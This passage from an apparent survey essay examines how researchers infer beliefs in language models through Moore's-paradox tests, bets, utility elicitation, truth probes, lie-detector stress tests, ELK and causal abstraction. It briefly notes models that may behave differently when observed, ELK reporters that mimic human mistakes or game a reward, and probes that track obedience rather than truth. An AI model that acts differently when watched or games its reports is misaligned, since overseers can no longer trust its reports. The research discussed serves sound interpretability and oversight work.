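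Most models sometimes ruled out Moore's sentence in a situation, but still judged that situation possible when given the sentence. With reasoning, this happened in 27% to 58% of the situations where a model had ruled out the sentence, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, the range was 2% to 34%. In one situation, Robin has checked and found that the proposition is true, but a feeling makes her believe the opposite. Most models predicted that she would deny the proposition and would not say Moore's sentence. Yet when given Moore's sentence, many of the same models inferred that she was in this situation. Only K2 36B-A4B was consistent in every situation both with and without reasoning.

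The reasoning traces suggest where the judgements came from. In 70% of the traces produced without a context, the models rejected the sentence by naming the paradox or by stating that sincere assertion implies belief. No trace contained reasoning from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. Zheng and colleagues, who treat the traces only as further behaviour, conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers.

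A learned rule is the better explanation for most of these models, but the rule has some content. "Sincere assertion implies belief" states a link between assertion and belief, and the models applied it differently when Robin was only reading. Someone who fully grasped the link would use it both to predict a speaker and to interpret one, but most of the models failed to use it consistently when they moved from predicting to interpreting.

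### Why a bet needs a payoff the model wants

The engineer may hope to learn more from the model's choices than from its statements. She offers it a choice between *s* points for certain and a bet that pays 10 points if the Ashford bridge carries a lorry and nothing if it fails. A model with credence *p* that the bridge will hold expects 10*p* points from the bet, so it should take the bet whenever *s* is below 10*p*. She raises *s* until the model switches to the certain points, and a switch at 9 points indicates a credence of 0.9.

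This works only if points are the model's only goal in making the choice. Suppose its credence is 0.9, but training has made it reluctant to endorse a bridge with any recorded defect, and this reluctance is equivalent to a loss of 3 points. It then takes the bet only when *s* is below 9 − 3 = 6, so the engineer wrongly infers a credence of 0.6. If points aren't a goal for the model at all, she can't infer its credence from the switch.

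Keeling and Street summarise Leonard Savage's theorem that an agent whose preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility with a unique credence function. The credence function is unique only on the assumption that the agent values each outcome equally in every state of the world. An interpreter who lets values vary with the state, as in the lorry example with the odd preference about detours, can again explain the same preferences by attributing different credences and adjusting the desires to match.

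A *scoring rule* is a formula that rewards accurate probabilities. Under one such rule, a model that reports probability *q* loses (1 − *q*)² points if the bridge holds and *q*² if it fails. If the model's credence that the bridge will hold is *p*, its expected loss is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. With *p* at 0.9, the expected loss is 0.09 points for reporting 0.9 and 0.18 for reporting 0.6. Only an agent that wants to keep its points has a reason to prefer the smaller loss. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica's satirical dialogue on a statistics blog, the speaker concedes that a model might not react to a scoring rule in its prompt, because it does not experience rewards as a person does.

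A model may not need experience to want points. On Stalnaker's account of desire, it only needs to be disposed to act in ways that would earn points if its beliefs were true. The engineer can test for this disposition by offering choices with certain payoffs. If the model takes 5 points when it could have 8, she should not interpret its bets as credences. If it reliably takes the better option across different wordings, including when the points are described as penalties to avoid, she has some reason to trust the bets. The model could still be playing the role of a contestant, who would make the same choices.

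### Inferring values from choices

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report when asked, from *revealed preferences*, which an observer infers from their choices. Comparing the two assumes that the statement and the choice express the same attitude. For a language model, both are usually text, and the "choice" often has no consequences.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the values of 23 models, mainly through stated preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and told it to answer with only the letter of the one it would prefer. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the results into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

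They then fitted a *utility*, a number for how much the model values an outcome, to these probabilities. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of preferring *x* to *y* is Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*)/√(σ*x*² + σ*y*²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 0.84. A good fit means that one ranking, with some noise, accounts for most of the choices.

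Larger models had more decisive preferences and fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. The probability that three options formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for random choices. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

Khan and colleagues challenge the forced choice, reporting that high-level findings from this work did not replicate when they let a model express indifference. A model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot rate ten lives saved in the United States and ten saved in Nigeria as equally valuable.

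Option order can also affect the answers, which Mazeika and colleagues tried to address by asking each question in both orders. If a model always answers "A", each outcome wins half the time and the fitted utilities are equal, so a pure order effect looks like indifference and creates no ranking. The results are harder to interpret when both order and content affect the answer. If a model picks the American lives every time they come first and 10% of the time when they come second, it picks them 55% of the time on average. The fit then gives those lives a slightly higher utility, although order has far more influence than content. Small leanings of this kind could form a consistent ranking without having much effect on what the model does elsewhere.

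The indifference option doesn't settle the matter either, because developers often train models to avoid taking sides between nationalities, and a model with a real preference might choose "indifferent" for that reason. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could ask the model to divide a relief budget between similar emergencies in different countries, without mentioning a comparison. The model should give more to the countries it favoured in the forced choices if it has a hidden preference, and about equal amounts if the forced choice created the preference.

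These choices also depend on what the model believes. The prompt asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. A model that values all lives equally could still prefer a rescue in one country to the same rescue in another if it thinks the rescue implies a larger disaster in one of them.

### Believing a claim or accepting it for a purpose

A model could consistently act as if Ashford were safe without believing it. Michael Bratman calls this attitude *acceptance*. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For example, a barrister may accept that her client is innocent while preparing the defence, but not when her brother asks whether to lend the client money.

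*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) uses the distinction between belief and acceptance to argue that internal measurements alone cannot identify beliefs. Like beliefs, acceptances influence predictions, appear in many domains and fit together fairly well, so a probe that finds a pattern associated with truth may have found either attitude. Friedman and Duede say that philosophers separate the two by varying the context. A belief stays the same across contexts and responds to evidence, while an acceptance depends on practical stakes.

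They therefore propose that researchers start by observing behaviour while varying the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools it can use and the earlier conversation. They draw an analogy with research on weakly electric fish. Scientists had studied how these fish respond to signals covering the whole body, but recognised only after watching them catch prey that such signals mostly came from other fish and that prey produced narrow, local ones. Testing with local signals then revealed a filtering mechanism in the brain that the scientists would otherwise have missed.

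Friedman and Duede give the example of an experiment in which Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views and also observed how they used software tools. A model might say whether governments should ban single-use plastics and then choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models had debated or read about an issue, their stated views shifted significantly and their choices shifted accordingly. Friedman and Duede point out that one can report this result without attributing any belief to the models. The result is therefore useful for predicting what a model will do after a long conversation, but a model playing a role would also show this agreement between statement and choice.

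They also ask for *severe* tests, an idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis passes a severe test only if it would almost certainly have failed had it been false. The engineer can design a severe test of whether the model believes a bridge is safe or only accepts it. She needs a measure that stakes should not affect, so she requires every plan to include a cost estimate and records the probability of bridge failure that the model uses in it. The model's choice of route is unsuitable because a believer who is 95% sure that a bridge is safe may send gravel across it and still refuse to send a bus full of children.

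Suppose that on the *belief hypothesis*, the model's credence that Ashford will fail is 0.05. On the *acceptance hypothesis*, its credence is 0.30, but it takes the bridge's strength for granted when planning cheap deliveries. Starting from the first row of the table, the engineer changes one thing at a time. The new report in the third row is five times as likely for a bridge that would fail as for one that would hold.

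| Task | Belief hypothesis | Acceptance hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Route for a load of gravel | 5% | 0% |
| Route for a bus full of children | 5% | 30% |
| Route for gravel, with the new report | 21% | 0% |
| Maintenance budget, with the original file | 5% | 30% |

The 21% comes from Bayes' rule, which turns odds of 1 to 19 into 5 to 19. The 0% in the third row assumes that one report is not enough to make the model abandon its working assumption.

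Friedman and Duede mention the view that beliefs can be *fragmented*, so that a person believes different things in different contexts. A fragmented believer might use 1% for gravel and 30% for the bus, which would look like acceptance. But after the new report, a fragmented believer should raise the 1% to about 5%, while someone who has merely accepted that the bridge is strong would leave it unchanged.

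The engineer should also check that the model's estimate guides its route. If it writes 5% but takes detours that make sense only at 50%, it may have written 5% only because cost estimates usually contain a number like that. Friedman and Duede note that a model may change its behaviour when it detects that someone is observing it, so she should also make the tasks look like ordinary work.

If all four estimates match the belief column and the routes follow from them, that is strong evidence against the acceptance hypothesis. It is a much weaker test of the role reading, because a model that consistently plays an inspector with a credence of 0.05 would produce the same four numbers and choose the same routes.

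## Reading beliefs from a model's internal activity

Two models that give the same answers and choose the same routes may differ in their activations. Suppose the model's answer is that Ashford is not safe, but its activations contain a pattern that normally accompanies false statements. The engineer would have evidence for the role reading that she could not get from any route plan. Researchers use truth probes to look for such patterns.

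### Training a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow a typical procedure. They take short statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and label each one 1 if true and 0 if false. They run each statement through a language model and record the activations at the final full stop, where the model can combine information from the whole sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of their four models, this gives 4,096 numbers per statement at each of 32 layers.

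The probe has one weight for each of these numbers. It subtracts the average activations, multiplies each result by its weight, and adds up the products to get a score *s*. It then converts the score into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). With only two activations, 2 and −1 after the subtraction, and weights of 0.8 and 0.1, the score is 1.5 and the output is 0.82. Training adjusts the weights until true statements get outputs near 1 and false ones near 0. Together, the weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a *truth direction*.

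Poulis and colleagues then test the probe on new statements. They measure its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. The AUROC is 1 if the probe ranks every true statement above every false one, 0.5 if it guesses, and 0 if that order is fully reversed.

A probe output of 0.82 does not mean that the model has a credence of 0.82. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an output of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain, or that the probe cannot separate true from false statements in that part of the activation space. It also questions using true and false labels as a stand-in for what the model knows. If a model wrongly believes that a town is in Spain, a perfect probe for its beliefs would classify the statement "The town is in Spain" as true, and the researcher would count this as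 an error because the statement is labelled false.

The probe may also have learned something about wording. To check this, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trains a second classifier on only the words of each statement and compares it with probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023. When the training statements compared numbers and the test statements were Spanish–English translations, the wording classifier scored 0.49, close to chance. The probes scored 0.97 for models with 13 billion and 70 billion weights, so they had learned more than wording.

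The result was different when the training statements said one number was larger than another and the test statements said one was smaller. The wording classifier scored 0.00, perhaps because it had learned that a statement starting with a big number is usually true. The probes scored 0.07 for the smaller model and 0.55 for the larger one. A probe that transfers well to one subject can fail on closely related sentences.

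### What the labels leave open

A high score shows that the activations carry information about the labels. The engineer needs the information principle, or something like it, to conclude that the activations also represent what the labels stand for. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the streets and the ink at the factory that printed it. The map represents only the streets, because only the information about them affects how its owner finds the way.

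The researcher also decides what the labels stand for. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain that training a probe requires settled, unambiguous claims, for which truth coincides with many other properties, such as being both true and easy to verify online, or being accepted by the scientific community. The table compares three possible labels. In its last row, Ashford has a dangerous crack that no inspection has found.

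| Statement | True? | Would most people say so? | Would an expert say so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penguins can fly | No | No | No |
| The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon | No | Probably | No |
| Ashford can carry a lorry | No | Yes | Yes |

If all the training statements are like the first two, the probe could be detecting any of the three properties, and testing it on more statements of the same kind would not show which. Adding popular misconceptions, such as the one about the Great Wall, separates common opinion from the other two. The Ashford case is harder to use because anyone writing labels would rely on the inspections and mark the statement as true.

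### Probes and negated statements

In an early study, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on plain statements such as "Penguins can fly". Herrmann and Levinstein later added negated statements such as "Penguins cannot fly" and report that accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. A probe that detected only whether a subject and a property go together, such as penguins and flying, would show a similar drop. It would classify every plain statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly, so its accuracy on an equal mix would be 50%.

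Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to identify beliefs without true/false labels, by searching the model's internal activity for a direction that gives consistent results on yes/no questions. Herrmann and Levinstein found that this method also failed on negated sentences. They argue that consistency is too weak a requirement, because a direction that tracks "most Westerners believe this" can be about as consistent as one that tracks "this is true".

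Researchers have since disagreed about the cause of these failures. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) attributes them more to the language models than to the probes. It compares, across several Llama models, the directions learned from plain and negated statements on the same topics, and finds that these directions are consistent only in the more capable models.

Poulis and colleagues found that whether a probe works on negated statements also depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities separated true from false almost perfectly on new plain statements from layer 4 onwards. But from layer 4 to layer 10, it scored close to 0 on negated statements, which means it ranked nearly all of them the wrong way round. In the middle layers, a probe trained the same way worked on both. One explanation is that the early layers represent whether the city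 and the country match, and only later layers reflect the word "not". A researcher who examined a single layer could therefore have concluded either that truth probes work on negated statements or that they don't.

These results concern simple facts, but Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that take several steps to check, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" or a claim about how many of five listed cities are in Germany. For these statements, probes could detect truth only in later layers, and they generalised less well as the number of steps grew. A model has to combine several entries in a file to judge whether Ashford is safe, so the engineer should not assume that a probe trained on city locations will work for bridges.

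### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, that an internal representation should meet before anyone treats it as a belief. If the engineer has found a direction that she hopes represents what the model takes to be true about Ashford, a rival hypothesis is that it represents what the model's current character would say.

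*Accuracy* requires the readings to be largely correct on questions where the model should have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this with the principle of charity, since an interpreter also starts with obvious matters such as whether it is raining. The condition counts against a direction that follows the opinions of an inspector who condemns sound bridges, but not against one that follows the opinions of a well-informed inspector.

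*Coherence* requires the readings to be logically consistent with each other and to stay the same when a sentence is rephrased. For example, "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should get the same reading as "Proust was French and Paris is in France." A sensible character's opinions would also meet these requirements.

*Uniformity* requires one decoding method to work across subjects, so that the engineer can train a probe on cities and apply it to bridges. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly practical. A model that tracked truth differently for every subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but a probe trained on one subject couldn't read them in another. But if a single character answers all the questions, its opinions could be as uniform as the model's own.

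*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. Testing this takes an intervention on the representation. In one example, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends a newspaper, that is evidence of use. But a model writing an inspector's lines would also use a representation of what the inspector thinks, and changing that representation would change the lines.

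A direction that tracks one well-informed character's opinions could therefore meet all four conditions. To distinguish these opinions from the model's beliefs, the engineer has to change the character and see whether the readings change too. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss whether a model's beliefs should remain stable over a conversation, but leave the question open because measurement techniques were too undeveloped at the time.

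### Black and white, mine and yours

A probe can also fail because the researcher labelled the right thing in the wrong terms. Researchers have decoded the board in Othello from a model's activations, as Herrmann and Levinstein mention. Two players take turns placing black and white discs, so a researcher might label each disc by its colour or by whether it belongs to the player about to move.

Suppose a model represents a disc as +1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. A black disc in a corner stays black for the rest of the game, but its activation changes each turn:

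| Player to move | Colour of the disc | Owner of the disc | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine | +1 |
| White | Black | Yours | −1 |
| Black | Black | Mine | +1 |

A linear probe for "black" would get +1 in about half of the positions and −1 in the rest, so it would do no better than guessing. The researcher might conclude that the model does not represent the board. If she relabelled the same discs "mine" and "yours", the probe would be perfect, although the model had not changed. The colour of a disc could be recovered all along, but only by combining the activation with whose turn it is, which a single direction cannot do.

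A model could represent claims by whether the current speaker would affirm them. A probe trained while the Assistant was speaking would then seem to detect truth. If the model began to speak as a flat-earther, the probe's readings would reverse for claims about the shape of the Earth, but not for claims about the location of Paris. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a dimension whose direction flips with the subject matter would have to be decoded differently for each subject, so it would fail their uniformity condition.

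### Probing a model that plays a false character

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether probes follow the facts or the character. They created 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and wrote about 100 yes/no questions for each. Three models answered every question both as the character and as a helpful assistant. Most of the earlier probes they tried separated the assistant's true answers from the characters' false ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B.

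Every false answer followed an instruction such as "You are a staunch flat-earther", and no true answer did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. To remove this clue, von Klinski and colleagues put both the true and the false answers after the character's instruction. The score of one probe, which reads the activations after the model is asked whether it lied, fell from 0.90 to 0.33, while another probe's score stayed at 0.90.

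Researchers traced some of the probes' failures to properties that usually accompany truth. In one test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction that the wrong answer followed. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, which suggests that they were partly tracking whether an answer followed instructions. Such a probe could classify a flat-earther's claim as true just because the model was following instructions when it made the claim.

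Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts, adding cases where the system prompt instructed the model to answer incorrectly. They labelled each answer by whether it was factually correct, so obedience no longer predicted the label. This probe scored 0.976 when both answers followed the character's instruction. Llama's activations still distinguish true answers from false ones when it is instructed to be a flat-earther, which favours the role reading of what Llama says in that character.

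It is less clear whose opinion the new probe detects. Von Klinski and colleagues aimed to measure the model's "default belief", which they define as what the helpful Assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They discarded every question the Assistant got wrong, so "true" and "what the Assistant would say" give the same labels in their data. If the Assistant is a character, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah suggest, the probe may be detecting one character's opinion while the model speaks as another. Including a misconception that the Assistant reliably repeats would help to separate what is true from what the Assistant would say.

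Sturgeon and colleagues had also used truth probes on their historical characters. They scaled the probe scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1, then measured how much training raised the scores of false claims that each figure would have accepted. In Llama 3.3 70B, light fine-tuning raised these scores by only 0.05 and intensive character training by 0.124. For comparison, they fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice, which can make a model broadly malicious. This raised scores by 0.28 for falsehoods that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible.

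These readings agreed to some extent with the models' behaviour. Among the lightly trained characters, the model stood by a claim about 7% of the time when the claim's probe score was one standard deviation below average, and about 27% of the time when it was one standard deviation above. This weak relationship gives some reason to think the probe measures more than how a sentence sounds. But intensive character training changed the truth direction, so Sturgeon and colleagues had to train new probes for those models, again using labels based on what is true today.

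### When factuality flips in a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of role-play in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. Most of their tests used Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions about basic science and the model's identity, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and "Are you a large language model?" "Yes" was correct for half the questions. They put each answer into the model's turn and trained a probe on the activations at that word to predict whether the answer was factual.

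Lampinen and colleagues first tried the probe after telling the model that it was "opposite day" and showing it a few reversed answers. The probe's readings flipped, so it classified false answers as factual. It had apparently learned to detect the expected answer, which is usually also the true one. They therefore trained a new probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day conversation, always labelling answers by whether they were factually true. They used this more robust probe in the main experiments.

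The researchers then took two conversations produced by other models and replayed them to Gemma as if Gemma had written the replies. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. After each exchange, the researchers measured the *factuality margin*, which is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the false one, summed over all the questions. If the factual answer to a question scores 3 and the false one −2, that question contributes 5. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, it contributes −3.

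The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same in both conversations, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative, so the probe now scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones. The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
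|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The researchers had to judge which answers about consciousness were correct, and they included the chakras conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous. The flip also occurred when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. It was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-weight version, and a 4-billion-weight version showed little change. Qwen3 14B also flipped on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions too poorly at the start for the researchers to measure a change.

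The belief reading and the role reading can both explain why the probe's results shifted on questions about consciousness or chakras but barely moved on general questions. On the belief reading, the model changed its beliefs about consciousness or chakras but kept its beliefs about sound in space because nothing in the conversation was relevant to them. On the role reading, the probe's direction tracks what the current speaker would affirm, and a speaker who claims to be a god can still agree that sound does not travel through a vacuum.

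Lampinen and colleagues favour the role reading, partly because of a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. As Gemma took each side in turn, the margin swung back and forth. If Gemma were a single believer, it would have had to change its mind with every reply. A defender of the belief reading could say that each side of the argument is a separate agent with its own beliefs, but then an agent is hard to distinguish from a role.

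In another comparison, Gemma's turn contained a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun. The margin hardly changed, although the story was full of false claims. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adapts more when a conversation casts it in a role. But a sensible believer would also ignore an openly fictional story, so this comparison is less decisive.

The engineer could separate the two explanations by telling the model that it will play an inspector, and that a coin toss has decided whether he will call Ashford safe or unsafe. The model would argue for the assigned side over several turns without introducing any new facts, and she would then measure the margin for questions about the bridge. The coin toss is not evidence about the bridge, so a rational believer's margin should be the same whichever side was assigned. If the direction tracks the speaker, the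 margin should change sign with the assigned side. In other runs, she should assign no role and supply a genuine report of cracked bearings, to check that the probe can detect a change of belief.

The model might also persuade itself by arguing. To test for this, the engineer can end the role-play without offering any reason to doubt what the inspector said. If the model had argued itself into a belief, that belief should outlast the role-play, but a role should not. Lampinen and colleagues tried something similar at the end of the chakras conversation, when the user asked for a review and the model criticised its earlier claims. The margin partly recovered, but the review gave the model both a new role and new arguments, so either could explain the recovery.

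The flip also seems to conflict with von Klinski and colleagues' finding that probes could still track the facts when a model answered as a flat-earther. But they set up each character with a short instruction and asked it one question at a time, whereas Lampinen's conversations built up over many turns. The two studies also trained their probes on different data. Both used Gemma 3 27B, so running the new probe for that model on the chakras conversation would show whether the probe still tracks the facts after a long role-play.

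### Eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers trained all these probes on statements that people could check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how to find out what a model knows when people cannot check the answer, as with Ashford's undiscovered crack. They wrote for the Alignment Research Center, which considers the problem central to making AI systems do what people intend.

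Their main example is an AI system that operates a vault to protect a diamond. As *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes it, the system contains a *predictor*, which predicts the result of each possible action and generates a video of it. Developers add a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" A truth probe is a very simple reporter.

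The developers hope to train a *direct translator*, which reports what the predictor represents about the diamond. But they might get a *human simulator*, which reports what a person watching the video would conclude. If the diamond is in place and the video shows it, both answer "Yes". The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* contrasts this with a case where the diamond is gone but the video still shows it, so the direct translator answers "No" and the human simulator answers "Yes".

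Training cannot separate the two reporters if people supply the labels and judge every training case correctly, because both reporters then give the right answer every time, however many cases there are. If the labels include a theft that people missed, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces their mistake. The human simulator's "Yes" also fits the role reading, since a human observer would say the same.

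One proposal rewards reporters whose answers vary more, since the direct translator distinguishes between situations that look the same on camera. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that earns the reward by adding random variation to its answers, without reporting anything about the diamond. Another proposal alters the predictor's internal state to represent a theft while the video stays the same, and rejects any reporter that still answers "Yes". But the developers would need to know which alteration represents a theft, and they wanted the reporter in order to learn what the predictor's states represent.

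The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a way to avoid translation. Researchers would find the normal reason the diamond appears on camera, then look for cases where it appears for a different reason. The normal reason is roughly that nothing has disturbed the diamond. If a thief replaced it with a perfect copy, the video would look right, but the normal reason would no longer apply. A harmless change, such as a new camera, might also alter the reason, so the method would have to distinguish unusual cases from dangerous ones.

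*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes varying the quality of supervision during training. The model learns to answer for evaluators who range from poor to good, which gives it examples of how answers change when an evaluator can see more. In use, the developers ask it to answer for an ideal evaluator. But all the evaluators in training have limits, so the model could learn to predict what a very well-equipped human would conclude. Its answers would then be wrong about, for example, a crack that even the best equipment in training would have missed.

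These proposals also differ in how much they assume about the predictor's concepts. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *Core assumptions of ELK* argues that the problem is solvable only if the predictor has something like the human concept of a diamond. Otherwise there might be no natural difference between the direct translator and the human simulator. A model that predicts how Ashford will behave might represent the stress at thousands of points but have no concept that corresponds to "safe". A reporter would then have to derive an answer from the stresses, and different methods could give the same answer for every inspected bridge but different answers for Ashford.

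## Testing a reading by changing the model's internal activity

A probe can find a pattern that accompanies weak bridges even if the model never uses it. Suppose the files for weak bridges usually mention cracks and give a poor load-test figure. The model might answer "not safe" because of the pattern the probe found. Or it might produce the pattern while reading about cracks and then base its answer on the load-test figure, which it processes elsewhere. The correlation between the pattern and weak bridges would be the same in both cases.

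An *intervention*, a deliberate change to activations, can distinguish them. The engineer runs the model on the file for Ashford, which is weak, and records the pattern. She then runs it on the file for Burton, which is strong, and replaces Burton's pattern with Ashford's. This procedure, called an *interchange intervention* or activation patching, tests whether the pattern meets Chalmers's use principle. The model's answer about Burton should change from "safe" to "not safe" if the model uses the pattern, and stay the same if the pattern is a by-product.

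The prediction still needs auxiliary assumptions. If the answer does not change, the model may normally use the pattern but have a second pathway that compensates when the engineer alters it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this "hydra effect" among the reasons interventions can mislead. If the answer does change, the engineer may have overwritten other information along with the pattern, or put the network into a state it never reaches by itself.

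A successful swap does not distinguish the belief reading from the role reading, and neither does Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition. To distinguish them, the engineer could try to change the role instead. She would look for activity that differs with and without the line about the nervous inspector, and replace it with activity from a run without that line. The answer about Ashford should change under the role reading but not under the belief reading. She would also need to show that the activity she replaced represents the role and not, for example, a general caution about bridges.

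### Causal abstraction

Researchers often want to test a whole algorithm rather than one pattern. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains when a network implements an algorithm. It describes both as causal models, each with a set of variables and a rule for each variable that computes its value from others. An intervention replaces a rule, most simply by fixing a variable at a chosen value.

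An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if a mapping between them satisfies this equation for every intervention *i* that the mapping covers:

τ(Run(*N*ᵢ)) = Run(*A*_ω(*i*))

Here *N*ᵢ is the network after the intervention, and Run gives the values of all its variables. The function τ translates the network's activations into values of the variables in the algorithm *A*, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on *A*. The equation means that intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same values as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it.

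Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task from psychology. A child sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. One algorithm first computes *B*₁, which is 1 if the first pair matches, and *B*₂, which is 1 if the second does. It then answers "yes" if *B*₁ equals *B*₂.

In the hand-built network, two units compare the first pair of inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂. One unit's activity is *x*₁ − *x*₂ and the other's is *x*₂ − *x*₁, with any negative result set to 0. If the inputs are both 1, both units are at 0. If the inputs are 1 and 0, the units are at 1 and 0. Under the mapping, equal activity in the two units therefore corresponds to *B*₁ = 1 and unequal activity to *B*₁ = 0. If a researcher forces the units to 1 and 0, the network should give the same output as the algorithm does when *B*₁ is 0, whatever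 the second pair of inputs is.

Trained networks usually spread information over many units, so researchers describe a layer's activations in new coordinates, make the swap in those coordinates and convert the result back. In a network that had learned the task, researchers found this algorithm just by rotating the coordinate axes, after failing to find it in groups of individual units. They usually report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

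### AND or NAND

Different descriptions of the same network can both get a perfect score. Suppose a small network decides whether a lorry should take a detour. It has three inputs, each 0 or 1, for whether the bridge is cracked, whether the lorry is heavy and whether the road is flooded. A hidden unit has activity 4 when the bridge is cracked and the lorry is heavy, and 0 otherwise. The network outputs 1, for a detour, if the hidden unit is at 4 or the road is flooded.

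If high activity counts as 1, the hidden unit computes *m* = cracked AND heavy, and the output is *m* OR flooded. If low activity counts as 1, the same unit computes *n* = cracked NAND heavy, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and the output is (NOT *n*) OR flooded. The table shows what each description predicts when a researcher sets the hidden unit by hand.

| Activity set to | Flooded | AND description | NAND description | Network's output |
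|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | *m* = 1, output 1 | *n* = 0, output 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | *m* = 1, output 1 | *n* = 0, output 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | *m* = 0, output 0 | *n* = 1, output 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | *m* = 0, output 1 | *n* = 1, output 1 | 1 |

The two descriptions also agree in other networks. Suppose a hidden variable is *m* = *f*(*x*) and the output is *g*(*m*, *z*), where *x* and *z* are inputs. If we define *n* as 1 − *m*, then *n* = 1 − *f*(*x*) and the output is *g*(1 − *n*, *z*). Since 1 − *n* always equals *m*, the two descriptions give the same output for every input and every setting of the hidden unit. As with the permuted bridge language, the relabelling works only if the rest of the description changes to match. Someone who switched to NAND but kept the old output rule would predict detours around sound bridges.

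The choice between these descriptions doesn't matter for most purposes, because activity of 4 indicates a cracked bridge and a heavy lorry on both. It could matter for a thought log that recorded a judgement only when a variable had the value 1. Such a log would record judgements that a crossing is dangerous if it used the AND description, and judgements that a crossing is acceptable if it used the NAND description.

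A more thorough relabelling swaps 0 and 1 in the inputs as well, which turns AND into OR. Researchers rule this out by fixing how the mapping treats inputs and outputs. For a language model these are tokens, so the mapping can specify that the model received the token "cracked" and produced the token "safe", but not what the model means by either. The engineer was therefore already interpreting the first input when describing it as "whether the bridge is cracked".

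### Counting rival explanations

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looks for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. It does not count relabellings of 0 and 1 as separate explanations, so swapping AND and NAND does not add to its totals.

The researchers' first network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three units each. An algorithm could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is. They wanted to know whether the usual tests would identify a single algorithm and a single part of the network that carries it out.

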